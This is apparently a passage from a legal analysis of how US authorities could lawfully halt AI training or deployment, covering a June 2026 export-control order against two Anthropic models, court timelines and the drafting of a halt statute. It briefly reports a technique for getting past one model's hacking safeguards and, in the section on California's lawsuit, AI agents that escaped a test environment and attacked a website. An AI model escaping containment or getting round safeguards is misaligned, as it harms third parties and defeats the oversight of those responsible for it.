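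Colgan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the law as a whole, finding that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power as quickly as an emergency would demand. If the companies would not act voluntarily, they wrote, the realistic way to get a shutdown would be through the courts. The government would still need legal authority, because a judge asked to order an operator to stop will want to know what law the operator is breaking.

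Order A would therefore fail under the best reading of section 202(c) unless it coincided with a power shortage, and even then it could only move the campus off the grid. A judge would not need the major questions doctrine to reach that result. If the judge did apply the doctrine, the Energy Department would look like the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention when it tried to regulate landlords, because the department knows about electricity, not about what models do. Order B fits the statute even less well, because a utility can measure how much power a building draws but not whether the building is training one very large model or ten smaller ones.

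### The powers side by side

The last two columns assume that the government's reason is the danger of a model, and not a shortage of computing or electricity.

| Statute | Verb | Object | Trigger | Fit with Order A (one campus, 72 hours) | Fit with Order B (all runs above 10^27 operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, priority power | "require acceptance and performance" | Contracts and orders | President considers it necessary or appropriate for national defense | Poor, unless the government needs the computing itself | None |
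| Defense Production Act, allocation power | "allocate" | "materials, services, and facilities" | Same, plus findings of scarcity to control a material in the civilian market | Weak | Very weak, and a major question |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Obtain | Information | Need to administer or enforce the act | Can help identify the site but cannot stop it | Can support reporting but not a ban |
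| Communications Act, section 606(c) | "cause the closing" | Radio stations, and devices usable for navigation beyond five miles | Proclaimed war, threat of war, disaster or other national emergency, or to preserve neutrality | None, apart from radio links | None |
| Communications Act, section 606(d) | "cause the closing" | "any facility or station for wire communication" | Proclaimed state or threat of war involving the United States | Fair for network links, weak for the computing halls | Very weak, and a major question |
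| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | "require" | Temporary connections, and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity | War or an electricity emergency | Very weak, and backup generators could defeat it | None |

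## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The federal government came closest to a halt order in June 2026, when it used export control law rather than any of these statutes. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

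The order restricted access to models but did not close a computing facility. Anthropic's other models stayed in service, and Commerce did not tell the company to shut down machines or stop training. Still, within hours the order took offline a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards meant to block hacking tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for cyber defense.

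Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to apply for a license before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person". That term includes most people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's own staff in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, while the law firm HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

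Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. In a second letter, on June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that this letter did not lift the controls on Fable 5. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had promised to give the government expanded early access to its most powerful new models, quickly report ways around its safeguards, and provide computing power for government tests.

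### The disputed flaw

Both sides agree that someone found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, found it.

The government's account comes mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An unnamed official told Axios much the same (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026), adding that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses.

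Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and said this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company's June 30 account added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But it said every other model that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time.

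Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check its claim. The government did not publish its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the center's experts tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

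This evidence could have decided an ordinary APA case, because a judge would ask why Commerce restricted one company's model if rival models could do the same thing. A judge in an export control case might never reach that question.

### The provisions Commerce relied on

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main law on exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations.

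Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for a named item or transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce has often used such letters to stop American firms from selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the tool is familiar but the order's breadth is unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

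Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), is a Commerce regulation that allows an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That is an odd basis for denying access to a Canadian programmer. Commerce's best answer is that spies lie about where they are, so a control limited to China would not stop a Chinese officer who opened an account through a front company in Toronto. This argument could justify checks on foreign customers, and perhaps a short worldwide pause while Anthropic set them up. It doesn't justify cutting off Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whose identities the company already knew.

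The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), concerns emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. Its text helps Commerce in two ways. It mentions "interim controls", such as telling a person that an export needs a license, so Congress plainly approved of letters to single companies. It also calls for "appropriate" controls, and *Loper Bright* treats the word "appropriate" as a sign of discretion.

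But the controls must apply to technology that the government has "identified" under section 4817(a), through a process that includes a period for public comment. The government did not identify Fable 5 through any such process in the three days between its release and the letter. Commerce could reply that interim controls exist because the full process is slow. It could add that ECRA does not define an emerging technology, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to ease path to export controls on critical technologies* notes, and that the department had put AI on a list of candidates for public comment in 2018. The text still favors the company, because an interim control lets Commerce act before publishing a regulation but applies only to technology that the government has already identified.

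Four House members, two from each party, raised this problem in a June 18 letter that Rep. Sam Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, what allowed it to do so. They also asked what evidence there was of a military intelligence risk and whether other models had the same capability. Kessler later told the House committee that is-informed letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that license applications usually get. That answer does not address the public comment requirement in section 4817(a).

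The House members also asked whether Commerce was relying on 50 U.S.C. 4813(a)(15), which accounts of the order do not list among its stated grounds. That provision directs Commerce to maintain ways of informing people, "individually by specific notice" or by regulation, that they need a license to export. It would help Commerce defend the use of a private letter, but Commerce would still face the harder problem of showing that the company is exporting something, since the provision covers only licenses "to export."

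### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Sending a controlled item abroad is an export, and so is releasing controlled "technology" to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. The US Code's *Export Control Reform* defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". When a customer in Paris types a question into Fable 5, the model runs on Anthropic's servers, which send back only the answer. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

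The weights are the numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run it. They are the easiest of the three to treat as technology, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. A control on weights would cover only foreign employees who work with them directly. Those employees were among the first people Commerce exempted on June 26, at least for Mythos 5.

Commerce's best argument concerns the models' answers. If Fable 5 wrote a working attack program for a foreign user, the answer might be information necessary to develop hacking tools that the regulations already control. Anthropic would clearly have released that information, since the user could read it on a screen. But this theory covers only dangerous answers, and Lutnick required a license for the models as a whole. He also did not say which controlled items the answers would help anyone develop. The regulations also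 exempt published information, which would exclude many answers about vulnerabilities that were already public.

To justify cutting off all access, Commerce would probably have to point to the risk of distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model to copy the first one's abilities. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Commerce could argue that if foreigners can extract a model's abilities through its answers, letting them use the model is little different from handing it over.

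Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two obstacles in the regulations. In 2016 BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed export rule. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from object code to the human-readable source code, much as a rival can distill a model, but BIS does not treat that possibility as a release of the source. The comparison to object code is strong for a foreign student using Fable 5 in Boston but weaker for the customer in Paris, because sending object code abroad is still an export. The better argument for the Paris customer is that Anthropic sent no program at all.

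Commerce's earlier advice weakens its position more than either comparison does. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet, without giving them the software or its source code, was not an export. All three opinions were still on its website when Lutnick signed the order, according to Mayer Brown. A court deciding how much respect to give the new position under Skidmore would therefore see that the agency had contradicted its own advice without explanation.

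Commerce might ask for more than Skidmore respect, because "release" appears in its own regulations as well as in the statute. *Loper Bright* left in place *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), under which courts sometimes accept an agency's reading of its own unclear regulation. But under *Kisor*, courts do not defer to a new reading that unfairly surprises companies that relied on the old one.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' remote use of technology covered by the export regulations, but it had not become law when the order arrived. The bill is stronger evidence against Commerce's authority than the pending halt bills are against other agencies' authority, because BIS had told companies for years that remote use fell outside its rules.

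The best reading of ECRA therefore depends on who receives what:

| Situation | Does Commerce's power over exports cover it? |
|---|---|
| A foreign engineer at Anthropic in California works with the weights | Probably |
| A user in Paris receives a new, working attack program | Possibly, if the program is "technology" for a controlled item |
| A user in Paris gets help drafting a contract | Probably not |
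| A French student in Boston gets the same help | Probably not |
| An American in Boston gets the same help | No |

Lutnick's order covered the first four situations without distinguishing between them. Anthropic's shutdown added the fifth.

Commerce has a narrower option that avoids the dispute over exports. ECRA also lets the President control what Americans do to support foreign military intelligence services, whether or not they export anything. An order under that power could bar Anthropic from serving users linked to Chinese military intelligence, but it could not plausibly cover every foreigner.

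### Suing without the APA

This matters only if a court can decide what the statute means. Someone challenging a halt order would normally sue under the APA and cite *Loper Bright*. But 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a) removes that option for most export control decisions, because it exempts functions exercised under ECRA, with limited exceptions, from the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review.

Section 706 of the APA, the basis of *Loper Bright*, is among the sections that do not apply. The challenger also loses the APA's right to sue and its ban on arbitrary decisions, so Anthropic's evidence about weaker models might never count. ECRA states a policy of using export controls only as far as necessary and only after fully considering their effect on the US economy, but a company has no obvious way to enforce that policy without the APA.

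Despite the exemption, a company can still argue in court that the order violates the Constitution, for example by restricting speech or denying it a fair process. It can also argue that the official acted outside the statute, which lawyers call an ultra vires claim. Courts accepted such claims long before the APA. In *American School of Magnetic Healing v. McAnnulty* (1902), the Supreme Court let a school that claimed to cure illness with the mind sue a postmaster who had stopped its mail. The justices read the mail fraud statutes for themselves and found that they did not cover the school.

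A much harder test comes from *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). The labor board had put professional employees in a bargaining unit with other workers without letting the professionals vote, which the statute expressly forbade. Courts have since used the case to require proof that an agency plainly broke a specific and mandatory prohibition. The Supreme Court compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass in its 2025 nuclear waste decision, which also left the major questions issue undecided.

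In a June brief in an unrelated disability rights case, ACLU of DC (2026) argued that courts should follow *McAnnulty* unless a statute limits judicial review. Even if judges accept that, the government would argue that ECRA's exemption is such a limit. The federal appeals court in Washington already sided with the government in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), in which a Chinese clothing maker challenged Commerce's decision to put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labor. The court applied the strict test because of the exemption and refused to suspend the listing.

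The choice of test could decide a case like Anthropic's. Under *McAnnulty*, the judge would look for the best reading of "export", much as *Loper Bright* requires, and Commerce would probably lose on most foreign users. *Leedom* would give Commerce more leeway than *Chevron* deference did, because the agency could be wrong about the best reading and still win as long as it had not broken a clear prohibition.

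Some export control decisions do break a clear prohibition. An article on Lawfare argues that the government did so when it made a share of chip revenue a condition of export licenses to China, because ECRA bars Commerce from charging a fee in connection with a license application. No sentence in ECRA bars Commerce from controlling remote access to software. The closest is section 4813(b), which forbids using ECRA against items that IEEPA exempts, including informational materials under the Berman Amendment. The Harvard essay treats that limit as missing from export control law, but it is in the text of the US Code. A developer would still have to show that a model or its answers plainly count as informational materials.

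A challenger would also have good facts for a major questions argument. Commerce had never before controlled access to an AI model, and if using a model remotely is an export, it could demand licenses for a large part of the American cloud industry. But Justice Kavanaugh's argument for exempting foreign affairs statutes from the doctrine fits an export law much better than it fits the closure of a campus in Ohio. The doctrine is also hard to reconcile with the *Leedom* test. The doctrine requires that Congress clearly granted the power, while a challenger under *Leedom* must show that Congress clearly denied it. Congress did neither for remote access.

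A company could instead ignore the order and raise its arguments when the government tried to punish it. The government must hold a formal hearing before imposing a civil penalty. However, the maximum civil penalty under ECRA is at least $300,000 per violation, so a developer could in theory owe $3 billion if each of 10,000 foreign users counted as a violation. Executives who willfully break the law face up to 20 years in prison.

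### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case management software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

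Legion was well placed to sue because it had a contract to use Fable 5 and employed people whom the order directly covered, so it could point to a loss of its own. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed Commerce had gone beyond what ECRA, IEEPA and the APA allow. Legion also argued that the models were informational materials.

The APA claim would have faced ECRA's exemption. Legion's natural reply was that the exemption protects only functions exercised "under" ECRA, and so does not cover an order outside the statute. But this reading would let any challenger escape the exemption by alleging that Commerce had misread the law, so the exemption would have little effect in disputes about the agency's power.

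The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### An order that no court reviewed

Commerce now has an example of an is-informed letter that worked, and Kessler has used it. He told the House committee that AI companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the President's June executive order. The threat is credible, but the letter is very weak legal authority, because no judge approved it and courts would give little Skidmore respect to a single order that lasted 18 days.

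Anthropic's compliance is no evidence that the order was lawful either. The company was already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, so it was willing to go to court. But in this case it faced heavy penalties, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and officials were offering to talk. HSF Kramer concludes that negotiating may get a company a faster and better result than suing. If other developers agree, Commerce could go on using a doubtful power for years without having to defend it in court.

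Commerce could not use a letter like this one to impose Order A, the 72-hour stop at a single campus. It could keep foreign staff away from the models there and cut off foreign customers, but American staff could keep the machines running for American users. Commerce could not impose Order B this way either. Barring foreign researchers from every training run above 10^27 operations would slow developers, perhaps badly, but would not stop the runs.

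The June shutdown depended on Anthropic's inability to tell which of its users were Americans. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. A developer with that information could obey a similar letter while keeping its models available to Americans.

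## How quickly a court could lift a halt order

Commerce's June letter was in effect for 18 days, and no judge ruled on it in that time. Even an unlawful order binds the company in practice until it expires, the agency withdraws it or a court stops it. The value of a good legal argument therefore depends on how soon a judge acts on it. For Order A, the 72-hour stop at one campus, a judge would have to act within three days.

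### Getting the case before a judge

To sue in federal court, a company must show that the order injures it and that a ruling in its favor would help. The operator of a facility idled by the order can easily show both, and so can a developer that rents machines there. A chip supplier worried about future sales would find this harder to show.

The APA also generally requires "final" agency action for judicial review. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final once the agency has finished deciding and the decision has legal consequences. A signed order to switch off the machines would qualify, but a phone call threatening a shutdown would not. Calling the order "interim" should not help the agency, because the agency would have nothing left to decide about those three days.

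The company can usually sue without first going through the agency's internal appeals, unless a statute requires them or the agency's own rules both require an appeal and suspend the order in the meantime. The Federal Power Act requires a company challenging an order under section 202(c), the emergency electricity power, to ask for a rehearing first, and the government can take 30 days to respond. A 72-hour order could therefore expire weeks before the company was entitled to sue.

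### What the company must show

The fastest remedy is a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue within hours and, in rare cases, before hearing from the government. It normally lasts up to 14 days. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the government and usually a hearing, but it can last until the case ends. Section 705 of the APA also lets a court stay (postpone) an agency's action while it reviews the case.

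For any of these, the company must show that it will probably win and will probably suffer irreparable harm without relief, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that relief serves the public interest. An appeals court can also pause an order for a few days while it reads the filings, without deciding who is likely to win.

The challengers' likely success on the law often matters most. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccination and Testing Standard* (2022) explains that the justices blocked the workplace vaccine rule because its challengers would probably win. The justices declined to weigh the lives the rule might save against its costs because they considered that a job for elected officials.

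Lost money is usually not irreparable harm, because the winner of a lawsuit can collect it later. But the APA does not allow damages against the government. In the Supreme Court's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the eviction case, the majority counted lost rent as a risk of irreparable harm because landlords might never recover it. A company losing $30 million a day in equipment time could make the same argument.

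The government could point out that developers sometimes pause work voluntarily. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from September 25 to October 1, 2026, according to a state complaint described in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). A developer that chose to pause for six days would have difficulty arguing that three days under a halt order would be ruinous.

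The government's best precedent on the public interest is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). A trial court had ordered the Navy to shut down its sonar whenever whales came close during training. The Supreme Court lifted that restriction because the need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm to whales, and it did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law. By the same reasoning, a judge who thought Order A was probably unlawful could still refuse to let a dangerous model restart over a weekend.

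The Supreme Court did something similar in June 2021, when it voted 5–4 to leave the CDC's eviction moratorium in place. Justice Kavanaugh, who supplied the fifth vote, wrote that the CDC had exceeded its authority, but that the moratorium was due to end in a few weeks and the extra time would help rental aid reach tenants. When the CDC then issued a new moratorium, he voted to end it. A trial judge could likewise leave an unlawful halt order in place until Monday, especially since it would be shorter than the moratorium and affect only one campus.

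### How long earlier actions lasted

| Action | Start | What the courts did | Time before it ended or a court stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eviction moratorium | September 4, 2020 | A trial judge ruled against it in May 2021 but put her ruling on hold | 330 days, when it expired |
| Second eviction moratorium | August 3, 2021 | The Supreme Court ended it on August 26, 2021 | 23 days |
| OSHA vaccine rule | November 5, 2021 | An appeals court blocked it on November 6, another revived it on December 17, and the Supreme Court blocked it on January 13, 2022 | 1 day, then another 27 |
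| Student loan relief | October 12, 2022 (formal notice) | An appeals court froze it on October 21, 2022 | 9 days |
| Clean Power Plan | October 23, 2015 (publication) | The Supreme Court blocked it on February 9, 2016 | 109 days |
| Emergency tariffs | February 4, 2025 | A trade court ruled against them on May 28, 2025, but they stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled on February 20, 2026 | 381 days |

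Several of these actions had little practical effect before courts stopped them. The Education Department had canceled no debt under its plan, and power plants did not yet have to cut emissions. OSHA's first deadline for employers was January 10, 2022 (JD Supra, 2022), so its rule imposed duties for three days before it was stopped. A halt order would be more like the eviction bans and tariffs, which cost people money from the start.

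Only the OSHA rule drew a court order within 72 hours, and that order came two months before employers had to do anything. Courts can also move fast when the harm is immediate. In January 2017 President Trump signed a ban on travelers from seven countries on a Friday afternoon, and by Saturday night a judge in Brooklyn had stopped officials from deporting people held at airports. But those people faced removal from the country, while an AI company would mostly lose money. After a documented accident, Order A would probably run its full 72 hours. If a judge lifted it after 24 hours, the company would avoid about $60 million of the $90 million cost of idle equipment.

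An indefinite order leaves time for full litigation. At the same campus, a halt that lasted as long as the second moratorium would idle about $690 million of equipment time, and one that lasted as long as the tariffs would idle more than $11 billion.

The tariffs lasted so long because winning in a trial court did not stop them. The trade court ruled less than four months after the first tariffs began, but an appeals court let the government keep collecting them during the appeal. Two of the small businesses also won in an ordinary trial court, but the Supreme Court ruled that their case belonged in the trade court and ordered it dismissed. If a company won a challenge to Order B, the nationwide ban on the largest training runs, the government would probably ask to keep enforcing the ban during its appeal.

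### When the President signs the order

The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the APA does not cover the President. A company challenging a presidential order therefore cannot use the APA to argue that the President's reasons were arbitrary or that the public had no chance to comment. Courts can review even less when a statute leaves the decision to the President. For that reason, the Supreme Court refused in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) to review President George H. W. Bush's decision to close the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard.

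The company can still sue the officials who enforce the order and argue that no statute authorized it. In the tariff case, the justices gave no deference to the President's interpretation of IEEPA, so the best reading of the statute matters even when the APA doesn't apply.

If an agency issues its own order to carry out the President's instruction, the company will argue that the APA applies to that order. This argument worked against the TikTok ban, where judges applied the APA to the Commerce Department's rules. The government will probably reply that the agency only passed on a presidential decision, and trial courts have disagreed about that argument.

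A court can also quickly lift an order signed by the President. In 1952, the Supreme Court ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills after 55 days.

### What happens after the 72 hours

Federal courts decide only live disputes, so if the halt order ended before the court ruled, the company's case would be moot unless it fell within an exception.

One exception covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review", a phrase the Supreme Court used in 1911 about an expired order from railroad regulators. The company must show that such orders end too soon for courts to review them fully, and that it can reasonably expect to face another one. Three days is plainly too short for full review, since the Supreme Court has found even two years too short.

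The second condition is awkward for a company that has repaired its cooling system, because it will want to say that the accident cannot happen again, but its case may continue only if another shutdown is likely. It can resolve this by arguing that the Secretary claims a power to stop the campus after minor incidents too, so even a safe operator should expect another order. Public statements by the Secretary about using the power again would support this argument.

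If the Secretary instead withdrew an order early to end a lawsuit, the government would have to show that it was unlikely to repeat the conduct. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and promised not to relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough to end his case.

An agency might issue one 72-hour order after another. By the second or third, a judge would have good reason to treat them as a single indefinite order, and it would be obvious that the agency might issue another.

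The company could also seek money after the halt ended by claiming that the government had taken its property without compensation. That claim would not become moot when the machines restarted, but payment is far from certain. In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed landlords to pursue such a claim over the eviction moratorium, while the owners of gold mines closed during the Second World War lost a similar claim.

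### Old rules and other companies

*Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024) gives new companies more time to challenge old regulations. A North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 sued in 2021 over a 2011 rule on debit card fees. The usual deadline for an APA suit is six years. Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court's Double Hammer to Agencies* (2024) explains that the period now starts when the rule injures the particular plaintiff, so the truck stop sued in time.

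*Corner Post* hardly matters to a company suing over a recent halt order, but it matters more if the order rests on an old regulation. Commerce last overhauled its Defense Production Act rules in 2014, including the provision that lets it direct a company to stop using a facility. A developer founded in 2025 could now ask a court to strike down that provision for everyone, instead of only defending itself against an order that applied it. The decision does not extend the shorter deadlines that some statutes set.

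*Trump v. CASA* (2025) limits how many companies one ruling can protect. Trial judges had blocked President Trump's birthright citizenship order nationwide. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that federal courts probably lack the power to issue such universal injunctions, and that an injunction may go only as far as needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

This changes almost nothing for Order A, because an injunction for the operator lets the only campus involved restart. It could matter a great deal for Order B, because if one developer won an injunction, its rivals might still have to keep their largest training runs switched off.

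Those rivals have two ways around the limit. They could ask to sue as a class, as the challengers to the citizenship order did within days of the ruling. Or, if an agency had issued Order B, they could ask a court to "set aside" the order for everybody under the APA, though the Supreme Court left open whether the APA allows that. Developers probably couldn't use the second option against a ban signed by the President, so they would depend more on class actions or on suing one by one.

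### When the government asks a court for the halt

A government can sue the company and ask a judge to order a halt, instead of ordering one itself and then defending it. The machines then keep running until the government persuades the judge, so any delay benefits the company.

California has taken this route against OpenAI. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company misled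 the public about its safeguards.

The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and to abate, or remove, a public nuisance. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That list does not include closing a data center, but a judge who agreed with the state could bar OpenAI from testing such models until it had adequate monitoring, which would halt part of a facility's work.

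OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards, which could help it argue that an injunction is unnecessary.

The suit avoids most of the dispute over agency power because the attorney general is asking a court for an order, not claiming a power to shut anything down. California's Unfair Competition Law expressly lets the attorney general sue and lets a court forbid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine do not apply, as with other state action under state law. The court would have to decide whether OpenAI broke the law and what order would fix the problem.

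California law also helps a government that needs a quick injunction. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county wanted to stop a waste site from accepting certain hazardous materials. The state's supreme court held that if a law specifically provides for injunctions and the government will probably win, judges should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the business. The business can rebut that presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.

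The drawbacks are the burden of proof and the time a suit takes. California sued about four months after the attack. Public nuisance law is also unpredictable when a state uses it against a whole line of business. California courts made paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, but the case lasted from 2000 until a settlement in 2019. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar theory against an opioid maker in 2021. OpenAI could also argue that a judge should leave complex technology policy to legislators, and California courts sometimes decline unfair competition cases for that reason.

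That last argument is stronger against a private lawsuit filed four days before the state's. Four nonprofits asked the same court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Such a ban would go further than Order B, which allows smaller training runs. Unlike the attorney general, the nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work, a kind of loss that California's supreme court accepted in a 2023 case about a doctors' association.

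The Federal Trade Commission could try something similar by asking a court for an injunction against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A case about false safety promises would be fairly conventional, but an injunction might only require the company to correct its statements. To stop the training itself, the commission would probably have to argue that dangerous training is "unfair", and the company could then raise the major questions doctrine after all.

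## Writing a halt power that would survive review

Most objections a company could raise today arise because the government would be relying on a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. Congress could remove many of them by passing a statute specifying who may stop what, on what grounds and for how long. It has already done this for other dangerous work. Federal inspectors can order miners out of an unsafe mine, EPA can stop a plant whose pollution threatens people nearby, and the Secretary of Transportation can shut down a pipeline.

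A clearly worded power without limits may still violate the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that Congress must give an agency a principle to guide any power it hands over.

### Three laws that let officials stop work

Section 107(a) of the Mine Act (30 U.S.C.) has had its present form since 1977. Section 303 of the Clean Air Act (42 U.S.C.) dates from 1970, and Congress last changed it in 1990. The pipeline power, 49 U.S.C. 60117(p), dates from 2016.

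| | Mine Act | Clean Air Act | Pipeline emergency orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An inspector finds an "imminent danger" | Evidence of "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment | An unsafe condition or practice creates an "imminent hazard" |
| Power | Order the operator to withdraw people from the dangerous area | Sue to stop the pollution, or issue "such orders as may be necessary" if a suit would be too slow | Impose "emergency restrictions, prohibitions, and safety measures" |
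| Duration | Until the danger and its cause are gone | 60 days, plus 14 days or longer if EPA sues | No fixed end, but an order can lapse 30 days after the operator asks for review |
| Review | A prompt hearing before an independent commission, then an appeals court, with no temporary relief | A court controls any long extension | A hearing at the agency, then expedited review in a district court |

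Courts have supported mine inspectors. In *Old Ben Coal Corp. v. Interior Board of Mine Operations Appeals* (1975), a federal appeals court considered a withdrawal order under an earlier version of the law. It said judges should uphold an inspector's decision unless the inspector abused the discretion Congress gave.

The Clean Air Act power has closed large plants. George Washington University's *Legislative History and a Recounting of § 303 Uses* shows that the original text only let EPA go to court, and only if state and local authorities had not acted. EPA used it that way in November 1971, when a federal judge ordered 23 companies around Birmingham, Alabama, to curb production until the air cleared. EPA later gained the power to issue orders itself. It used that power in May 2021, after oil droplets had fallen on homes near a refinery in the US Virgin Islands, to order the refinery to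 stop operating for up to 60 days. The government sued in July, just before the order would have expired.

The pipeline power has the most carefully written text of the three, though courts have had the least time to test it. PHMSA, the pipeline safety agency, says the power is meant to address dangers across part or all of the pipeline industry, as well as at a single site. That scope matters for Order B, the nationwide ban on the largest training runs.

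### The act and its object

A halt statute should say that the Secretary may "order the suspension of" AI training or operation. That would end the argument over whether "measures" includes turning machines off, and it would give Justice Gorsuch the express grant of authority he looks for.

Copying the Mine Act's verb, "withdraw", would be a mistake. Withdrawing people stops a mine, but a data center can go on training a model with nobody in the building. The Clean Air Act's "such orders as may be necessary" is also a poor model, since it resembles the public health law that failed to support the eviction ban. EPA has a stronger legal position than the officials in that case because the preceding sentence of section 303 mentions suits "to stop the emission of air pollutants", from which a judge can infer what kind of order Congress had in mind.

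The statute should also specify whether a suspension covers training, service to customers and the developer's internal copies of a model, so that an official who wants to suspend all three does not have to derive that authority from a single word. Cooling, security and monitoring should stay on. The operator should have to preserve the model and its records, because investigators will need them and the operator may want them to prove the order was wrong.

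Congress should choose the statute's object as carefully as its verb. If the statute refers to "a model or condition" at the facility, an order can respond to harm that a model causes far from the building. Congress should also let the Secretary issue orders to whoever controls the machines, since a landlord may have no access to a tenant's model.

The Mine Act is a useful model for limiting the scope of a halt order, because it requires the inspector to determine how far the danger extends and close only that area. At a campus with several tenants, a similar rule would usually confine an order to the affected halls.

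### The trigger and the evidence

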